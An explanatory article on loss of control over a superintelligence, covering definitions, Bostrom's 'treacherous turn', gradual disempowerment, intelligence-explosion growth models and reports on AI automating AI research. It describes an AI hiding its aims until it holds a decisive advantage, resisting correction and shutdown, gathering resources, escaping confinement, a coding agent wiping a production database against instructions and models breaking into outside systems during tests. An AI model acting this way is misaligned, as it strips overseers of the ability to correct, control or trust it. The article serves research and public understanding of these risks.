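# Loss of Control over a Superintelligence: Self-Improvement, Resource Acquisition and the Dispute over the Warnings

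## What would it mean to lose control of a superintelligence?

Loss of control over a superintelligence is a hypothetical outcome of artificial intelligence (AI) research. In the usual scenario, a company builds an AI that surpasses people at most intellectual work, including designing AI. The system improves itself, or designs successors, faster than its makers can follow. It pursues a goal they did not intend, and it gathers money, computing power and influence because these help with almost any goal. By the time people try to correct it or switch it off, they no longer can. Researchers and executives disagree about whether any of this will happen. Elon Musk has warned of it since 2014 while building AI himself. Mark Zuckerberg called such warnings irresponsible in 2017, and the two have continued to disagree.

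### The terms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field of thought. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. The standard is also higher than for "artificial general intelligence", which usually means an AI that at least matches people at almost all mental tasks.

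The worry concerns agents in particular, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running programs, sending messages or delegating tasks to other agents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that over 100 experts helped shape, adds that agents do this with little or no human oversight.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI's goals and behavior match what the people responsible for it intend. It can fail without any obvious mistake. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach that spot rather than to collect the coin, and during training both goals led to the same behavior.

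Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that an AI robustly pursuing what its developers wanted would stay controllable. Developers might also keep a misaligned AI under control if their safeguards were strong enough. Losing control therefore requires two failures, one in the AI's goals and one in the safeguards around it.

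There is no single accepted definition of "loss of control". Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it much more broadly, as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 is broader still. According to *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), the bill's definition would include an AI that operates beyond its intended scope.

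Whether an incident counts as loss of control can depend on how the term is defined. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, discusses a coding system that wiped an entire production database although its instructions forbade any changes. Nobody was able to "reliably direct" the system, so this was loss of control on a literal reading of the European code. It was not loss of control by the safety report's standard, because people regained control easily. The playbook used the safety report's 2025 edition, which spoke of "no clear path to regaining control", and noted that this left open whether a case would count if recovery was possible but ruinously expensive. The 2026 wording includes such cases.

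### How much control, and for how long

Stix and colleagues proposed grading the outcomes by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They read 130 works on the future of AI, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control, and graded the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage.

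| Degree | What it covers | Example | Scenarios, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | A shopping agent buys a product when its user had asked only for the cheapest option | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | An AI locks administrators out of critical systems; hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people pull the systems offline | 8 |
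| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | Human extinction | 4 |

They separated deviation from bounded loss using a threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, about $1.4 billion after inflation. None of their concrete scenarios fell below it, so they concluded that deviations, including everything AI had done by the time they wrote, should not count as loss of control.

The grading is useful, but the measurements behind it are weak. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart cannot distinguish a devastating event that people stop within an hour from a less severe one that lasts for years. They also excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain, and all four of their strict scenarios end in extinction. This omission matters because a takeover, in which AI systems gain enough power that humanity can no longer decide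 its own future, could be permanent even if most people stay alive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for extinction where regaining control is impossible, but also for a dystopia or the complete marginalisation of humanity, locked in indefinitely.

Another criticism is that all these definitions encourage people to picture one decisive moment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) advises against treating the problem as a "binary event" that a single intervention could prevent, and recommends institutions that can absorb a partial loss, reset and rebuild. This is sound advice for bounded cases, but it is less useful for a superintelligence, because the paper deliberately shifts its focus away from AI systems able to undermine human oversight completely. Stix and colleagues themselves concede that control may be lost gradually, and that it may be hard to say when it was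 lost.

### Misuse, malfunction and voluntary handover

When a criminal misuses an AI to write malware, the harm comes from a person who controls the AI, whereas nobody controls it in the superintelligence scenario. But misuse could also start a process that nobody could end. Bengio and colleagues note that someone might deliberately design or instruct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe AI systems should be free of it.

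The scenario also differs from an ordinary malfunction because the superintelligence is competent and works around obstacles, including human correction, whereas a broken system does nothing to resist repair. Stix and colleagues still count "pure malfunctions", failures with no misaligned goal behind them, among the possible triggers of a serious loss of control, and they expect some to occur even if researchers solve alignment.

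A handover that people choose is harder to separate from a loss of control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence without any AI seizing it. They say economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, buying and striking, and partly because these systems need people. Labour receives about 60% of US national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so firms and governments that neglect the population lose workers, customers and taxpayers.

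AI that does the work better and more cheaply removes the need for human labour. Companies that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented, and companies that profit from the change can spend the money on shaping law and public opinion in favour of more of it. Each step may be a sensible decision for whoever takes it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people remain wealthy but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

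Researchers call this passive loss of control, and they call it active when an AI works against oversight. Aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would remove the main cause of the active kind, but Kulveit and colleagues hold that it would not be enough to stop the passive kind. Their account is more convincing about the incentives than about whether the outcome is inevitable. Citizens could legislate while they still have the means. The reply that economic power will have distorted politics by then is a forecast with no close historical precedent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, also points out that they assume AI progress will continue without interruption.

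The two routes can combine, however. If people have already let an AI manage servers, payments and power grids because it was convenient, the AI would need to seize less to take control.

### From Turing to Bostrom

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a people who destroyed their machines because they feared the machines would one day overtake them. The mathematician Alan Turing cited the novel in a 1951 talk, published only after his death, in which he said that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a less resigned remark from the same year, in which Turing supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", though humans as a species would still feel humbled. People have disagreed ever since about whether turning off the power would work.

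I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes alongside Turing in the Second World War, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. He predicted that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat complains that writers who quote the passage usually drop this condition. The condition is strange because it makes people depend on the machine to learn how to control it. Good was nevertheless hopeful, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early. By 1998 he had changed his mind. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may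 be the last thing we ever invent* describes a biographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because he thought international competition would keep anyone from preventing a machine takeover.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected a runaway "beyond any hope of control" to follow. Vinge considered two ways of preventing this and rejected both. The first was physical confinement, which he compared to being locked in your house by captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, you would surely think of "helpful advice" that would also set you free. The second was to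 build rules into the machine's mind, but he argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and that competition would favour whoever left them out.

Vinge assumed that a confined superintelligence would want to escape. In his 2014 book, Bostrom tried to explain why it might. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, lays out the book's central argument as premises and a conclusion. One premise is that a superintelligence could bring any resource on Earth, including humans, under its control. Another, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine need not be benevolent. The conclusion is that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion.

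Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn". Suppose an AI aims to please its sponsor and works out that the surest method is to turn him into a grinning idiot. While it is still weak, it has reason to hide the idea until it holds a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody could resist. Good behaviour in a weak AI would then be poor evidence of how a strong one would behave, which makes the argument both troubling and hard to test.

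### Where AI stands in late 2026

No superintelligence exists in December 2026, but AI has quickly moved closer to one. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that long autonomous operation was not yet feasible. The strongest public models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, working alone or in large teams. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed four escapes of a sort, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had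 connected to the internet. A superintelligence would have to excel at open-ended work as well as at tasks with answers that a computer can verify, but AI remains weaker at open-ended work, where success can't be checked automatically. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between its performance on the two.

### The claims on which the scenario rests

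Whether the rest of the distance leads to loss of control depends on four claims.

1. Self-improvement: AI could take over the research that makes better AI, and the gains would compound until it far surpassed people.
2. The pursuit of resources: such an AI would seek money, computing power and influence, because these serve almost any goal, including one that nobody intended.
3. The ability to get them: it would succeed, in a world where people, companies, states and other AI systems already hold these things and guard them.
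4. The failure of human correction: people would notice too late, or would notice and still be unable to retrain the AI or shut it down.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A machine can be superb at research and have no tendency to gather power, and an AI that does try to acquire resources may be clumsy enough for its operators to catch it quickly. A takeover would require the other three claims to hold, but not self-improvement, which mainly affects how fast events would move and how much warning people would get. An AI that reached superhuman ability slowly, through ordinary human research, could still escape human control.

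## Could an AI make itself more intelligent, and how fast?

I. J. Good argued for an intelligence explosion in two sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. His argument has the following steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine could therefore design machines even better than itself.
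4. Those machines could do the same, so an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought the last step was beyond question, but the first two premises show only that the machine would design machines better than people do. They leave open whether it could improve on its own design, by how much, and how long each improvement would take. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if research runs short of something that AI can't supply.

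In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument as a series of steps. People first build an AI somewhat more intelligent than themselves. Because it is also better than they are at designing AI, it can build a successor that they could not, one more intelligent than itself by at least the same margin. Each successor does the same until one is superintelligent, unless a disaster or a deliberate decision stops the process.

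Each link depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supported it by observing that small differences in design ability between people seem to make an enormous difference to what they design. Alan Turing, for example, gave us the computer, while the average person has designed nothing comparable. This is suggestive, but it compares people at one moment, when the basic ideas of computing were still undiscovered, and the argument needs the pattern to hold at every link. If a 10% gain in intelligence instead let an AI build a successor only 5% better than itself, which built one 2.5% better, and so on, the chain could continue forever without producing an AI more than about 21% more intelligent than the people who started it.

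Chalmers himself thought that doubting proportionality might be "the most promising way to resist" the conclusion. The paper drew 26 commentaries, and in his reply he was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on this point. Economists have since taken it up, but because nobody agrees on what "10% more intelligent" would mean, they usually measure how efficiently AI software uses computing power instead.

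### Software, chips and factories

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could improve its successors. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training methods and data, and runs the improved system on existing chips. In the chip technology loop, it designs chips that can each do more computation. In the chip production loop, it helps build more factories to make more chips. An intelligence explosion might involve software alone, software and chip technology, or all three loops, which they call a "full-stack" explosion.

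The loops differ greatly in speed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that a company can put a better AI to work on research almost as soon as it has one, whereas better hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) writes that an AI can rewrite its scaffold, the program that connects it to tools, in seconds. He says that improving the main training process takes months, and that replacing the light-based process that prints the most advanced chips might take decades.

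Cunningham and colleagues add a financial loop, in which more capable AI earns more revenue or attracts more investment, and the company spends the money on chips and data. This loop is already running, but it too depends on how quickly factories can deliver. Most of the argument about a sudden explosion is therefore about whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress through better software, without new chips.

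### A model of the software loop

Most recent work on this question adapts a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI does with a given amount of computing power, and let R stand for research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 because people who work on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. With λ at 0.5, a company would need four times as many researchers to double its pace. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. With β at 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth from the same research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up, such as removing duplicated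 text from training data. If β is positive, progress slows unless the company keeps increasing its research effort.

Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in step with A, and writing A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^λ × A^(−β) = constant × A^(λ−β)

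Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If r is above 1, doubling total research effort more than doubles efficiency, which provides more than enough extra AI researchers to produce the next doubling.

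Suppose the first doubling of efficiency (A) takes 12 months. If λ−β is 0.5, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so the second doubling takes about 8.5 months. If λ−β is −0.5, each doubling divides the growth rate by about 1.41, so the second takes about 17 months.

| | Accelerating | Exponential | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ−β | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Example values | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | λ = 1, β = 1 | λ = 1, β = 1.5 |
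| r | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| First four doublings, in months | 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12, 17, 24, 34 |
| Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) | 3.3 years | 10 years | 75 years |

Modest differences in the exponents therefore separate a thousandfold gain within a few years from one that takes a lifetime.

### Why the curve would not reach infinity

In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum converges. Adding 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 months and so on gives 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41 months, so the equation implies that software becomes infinitely efficient at that point. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects this. An equation can describe a process well for a while and then stop applying, just as exponential growth describes a young population of animals until they run short of food. An intelligence explosion would probably level off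 too, and Ord lists several possible limits: those of silicon chips, neural networks, the available training data, or intelligence itself.

Ord also identifies a less familiar obstacle. The equation assumes that each improvement feeds back immediately, but an AI must first design, train and test its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and proves that A can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the accelerating example, the twentieth doubling would take about 12 hours. If the generation time could never fall below a week, for example, A would stay finite, because only finitely many improvements, each of finite size, would fit into any finite period. Ord expects that growth would speed up while AI replaced slow human steps, then settle into a much faster but steady exponential, and finally flatten.

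AI progress could still be dangerous if it did not keep accelerating. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. If r is below 1, progress would eventually slow, but the switch from human to AI researchers might already have produced a large jump. Loss of control depends on how much happens before people can respond, which is only partly determined by whether progress speeds up or slows in the long run.

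Ord also points out a larger gap in the model, which describes an explosion in the efficiency of AI labour but leaves out any increase in the intelligence of each AI researcher. Since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, Ord regards the model as something like a lower bound. But the model also assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

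### Is r above 1?

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In Tadepalli's figures, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Taking natural logarithms converts these multiples into growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 1.07.

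Other estimates also fall on both sides of 1. For computer chess, Tadepalli quotes 0.83, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12, from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares efficiency gains in several areas of software with the growth of research inputs, and puts r between 1 and 4. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses 1.2 for computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives 1.26 for vision and 1.89 for language models. The language model estimate is the only one of these with a range entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21.

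The figures suggest that r is above 1, but they are weak evidence. Ho and Whitfill regard their data as weak and their models as misspecified, and want experiments instead. Tadepalli notes that published rates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and that his own ratio combines measurements from different periods, with staff growth measured largely since late 2022 and efficiency from April 2024 to November 2025. All the estimates also come from years in which people did most of the research and companies kept adding chips. Nobody has observed whether the ratio would stay the same with AI researchers and no new chips.

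Davidson and Houlden simulated how large an intelligence explosion might be. They assumed an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32 times when AI takes over the research, a 60% chance that progress then accelerates, and a millionfold to ten-quadrillionfold improvement in efficiency before software reaches its limits. In about 60% of their simulations, at least three years of AI progress happened in one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years did. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that most of the inputs were guesses, that some came from asking five employees of AI labs, and that the formal presentation could make them look like evidence. The criticism is fair, because the simulation is useful for seeing what follows from a set of beliefs about the inputs but gives little reason to hold those beliefs.

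#### The 2026 revisions

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper changes the condition for an explosion by separating efficiency, how much work AI does per unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Research needs many different tasks, and strength in one does not fully make up for weakness in another. If AI became extremely efficient but could not do some of the tasks, people would have to do them, and this would slow the research. If AI could do nearly every task but never became more efficient, a fixed stock of chips would have to cover more tasks, with less computing power for each. An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability.

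Capability is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli starts from the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR defines as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that AI can complete half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He uses the distribution of work across short and long tasks to calculate that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of this progress that comes from larger training runs, he estimates returns of 3.45 on capability, well above 1, and only 1.07 on efficiency.

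Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. This figure depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, so he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. A more informative result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Whether one occurs depends largely on how fast AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance, which companies could measure better than outsiders can.

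In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues instead examined how strong the loop is now. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI. They estimate that raising an AI's score by one point requires software to become about 15% more efficient, which takes about 15% more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

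The actual gain appears to be smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive, over a period in which the company's models gained about 16 points. That is roughly 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the engineers overestimated their gain. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but that the gain per point has been rising and could cross the threshold soon. This is compatible with Tadepalli's result, because he calculated where the trends would lead as AI takes over more of the work. Together, the two papers suggest that an explosion had not started by the autumn of 2026 and that existing trends might or might not produce one.

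Ord is cautious about any such threshold because returns can be high over one stretch and low over the next, so a measurement today can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion later. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a temporary "growth spurt" might occur. If the programs that make chips run efficiently already achieve half of what is possible, AI can at most double their performance. Further progress would then depend on parts of the process that AI had not yet learned to improve.

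### Would computing power run short?

New training methods have to be tested, and tests on large models use a great deal of computing power. If AI supplied unlimited thinking but the number of chips stayed fixed, researchers might accumulate ideas faster than they could test them. This is the most important objection to a software explosion. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments use, so it does not address this objection.

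Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the objection with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Let K be the computing power available for experiments and L the amount of thinking. Giving the two equal weight, research effort is:

R = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. At σ = 0, thinking cannot replace experiments at all, and the formula gives the smaller of the two inputs. The table starts from one unit of each input and holds experiments fixed while AI multiplies the thinking.

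| Thinking multiplied by | Research effort if σ = 0 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 2,550 |

When σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling beyond which more AI labour doesn't help, while ideas keep getting harder to find. An explosion then requires β to be negative, so that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since a fixed team of people could then produce an explosion without AI. When σ is above 1, there is no ceiling, and the earlier condition, r above 1, is enough.

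Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from what AI companies buy. Computing power has become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company can easily substitute computing power for researchers, it should have responded by buying much more computing power per researcher. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and estimated σ at 2.58, which means that thinking can readily replace experiments.

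They also considered that experiments may have to get larger as AI models do. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so progress may depend on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its best model. When they allowed for this, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their mathematical model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

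The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what one assumes an experiment is. The data are also poor, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of the computing power used for research. They assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs only 10%. The estimates of σ would be distorted if the true ratio changed over the decade, though not if it was constant at some other value. Assuming a fixed ratio also fixes the number of large experiments a company can run. The second estimate of σ, which is near zero, depends on how that number changes, so it is weaker than it looks.

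Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so AI could keep speeding them up. This works if experiments that use less compute remain informative. But if companies use better algorithms to build more capable models, and then have to test ideas on those models, the number of relevant tests that fit on the same chips doesn't increase. Gains in efficiency cancel out this way in Whitfill and Wu's second version. AI could get around this limit if it became better than people at predicting a large model's behaviour from tests on a small one. A researcher who can learn from experiments a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many. AI with better judgement about which ideas to test would also waste fewer tests.

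The limit of 2.0 in the table assumes that experiments and thinking have equal weight. If experiments had a weight of 10% instead, research effort with σ at 0.5 could rise tenfold before levelling off. A shortage of computing power could therefore prevent endless acceleration but still allow years' worth of progress within months.

The size of training runs may also limit progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. Most of this difference comes from the move from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Many of the other improvements they tested helped about equally at every size. Cunningham and colleagues infer that if companies stopped adding chips, they might eventually have no runs large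 enough to benefit from better algorithms. The best way to settle the matter would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. They suggest using AI systems as the researchers, which would be cheaper, or at least asking research managers how much faster they would move with twice the staff or twice the chips.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

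In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes a stronger claim, that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this claim rests on "undersupported growth assumptions" and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides the strong evidence such an extraordinary claim needs. Bostrom, for example, described the speed of improvement as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of making further progress, and expected the difficulty to be low. Thorstad thinks Bostrom gave too little reason to expect it to stay low for long.

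Four specific objections support Thorstad's scepticism. Good ideas get harder to find. One slow part of a process can hold up all the others. Physical resources such as energy and materials are finite. And in areas such as chess, computing power has had to grow exponentially to produce what look like only steady gains in performance.

The growth models already allow for the first of these, as β, and they show that an explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find. Computer chips are the standard example. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That increase is only a little over four doublings of effort, while chip density doubled about 20 times in the same period, which makes r about 5. The example is therefore weaker support for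 Thorstad than it first appears. People had to supply the extra researchers, whereas in an AI feedback loop the improved AI would do the extra research. The example doesn't show that research on software would yield as much improvement, and the lower estimates of r for AI suggest that it may not.

The chess comparison depends on how playing strength is measured. Ord points out that an Elo rating, the standard measure in chess, is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength. Steady progress in Elo is therefore exponential progress in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, so the comparison doesn't strongly support either Thorstad or his opponents.

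The objection about physical limits is correct, but how much it matters depends on how far away those limits are. Davidson and Houlden assume there is room for at least a millionfold improvement, which would allow a great deal of change before the limits were reached, but that figure is a guess. The objection that the slow parts of a process hold back the whole is the strongest, and the dispute over computing power has not answered it.

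Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that growth in intelligence would continue over many generations of AI. However, a loss of control may not require sustained growth. An AI moderately better than the best people at most things, running in millions of copies, might be enough if it arrived before anyone had prepared for it. Much of Thorstad's critique does not refute this weaker claim.

### Would one system pull ahead?

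In an intelligence explosion, many companies might advance together, or a single AI might leave all the others behind. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", argued on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, about which was more likely.

Yudkowsky thought one project could take an AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or less, before anyone else could catch up. He pointed out that the human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar structure, yet people built cities and went to the Moon. Evolution could not use that intelligence to redesign the brain, but an AI could use its intelligence to rewrite its own code. On this view, a few deep insights into how intelligence works could matter more than everything a rival had accumulated.

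Hanson replied that useful ability comes from many small improvements and a large stock of knowledge, and that advances rarely depend on a few deep insights. Many teams produce these improvements and this knowledge, which spread through trade, imitation and employees who change jobs. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster without allowing one small group to outgrow everyone else. He expected AI to speed up growth in the same widely shared way.

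The AI of the 2020s partly fits both Yudkowsky's view and Hanson's. One general method, training a large neural network on enormous amounts of data, replaced many specialised ones, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But the method needs vast numbers of chips, and several companies have used it to build systems of similar ability, as Hanson would have predicted. Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that this all happened before AI did most of the research, so it is weak evidence of what will happen once it does.

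In the growth model, r determines how the efficiency gap changes between two companies on the same path, one six months behind the other. If r is 1 and efficiency doubles every 12 months, the leader's software is always 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. In the accelerating example above, the ratio starts at about 1.4 but reaches 2.6 after 31 months and 6.3 after 37. In the slowing example, it falls from about 1.5 to 1.2 over the same period. Yudkowsky's scenario is therefore more plausible if r is well above 1, and Ord warns that such widening gaps would make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

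The calculation leaves out the sharing that Hanson emphasised. A rival that copies or steals the leader's software closes the gap at once, so the leader's advantage would depend on secrecy as well as speed. The lead might also be concentrated in certain tasks. Cunningham and colleagues expect any near-term acceleration to mainly affect tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. A company could then be far ahead in writing efficient software but only slightly ahead in the negotiation, judgement and physical work that taking power would also require.

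## How much of its own research does AI do today?

By the autumn of 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research, while people still chose the questions and judged the answers. Growth models of an intelligence explosion describe what would happen once AI does all of this work, so whether and when they apply depends on how much work is left and how hard it is. Most figures come from the companies, which have commercial reasons to sound advanced.

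### What the companies report

The first figures were about code. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. In early 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing almost all their coding to AI.

The companies have since begun to report on research as a whole. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says people still choose what it researches and which findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or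 release a system.

By mid-August OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 days for every day that a human researcher worked, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures how long agents run, in units of eight hours. A night spent on a useless experiment adds as much to the total as a night that produces a discovery. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of agent use a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) reports the growth rate in its title. All these figures measure what goes into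 research, and they would rise even if the agents achieved very little.

Anthropic tried to measure AI's share of the work itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development (R&D) by August. The figure was under 1% in February. The scale behind these numbers runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for work that AI does with no human involvement, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). At level 4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. Claude did none of the work at level 5, but it was at least a collaborator on more than 90%.

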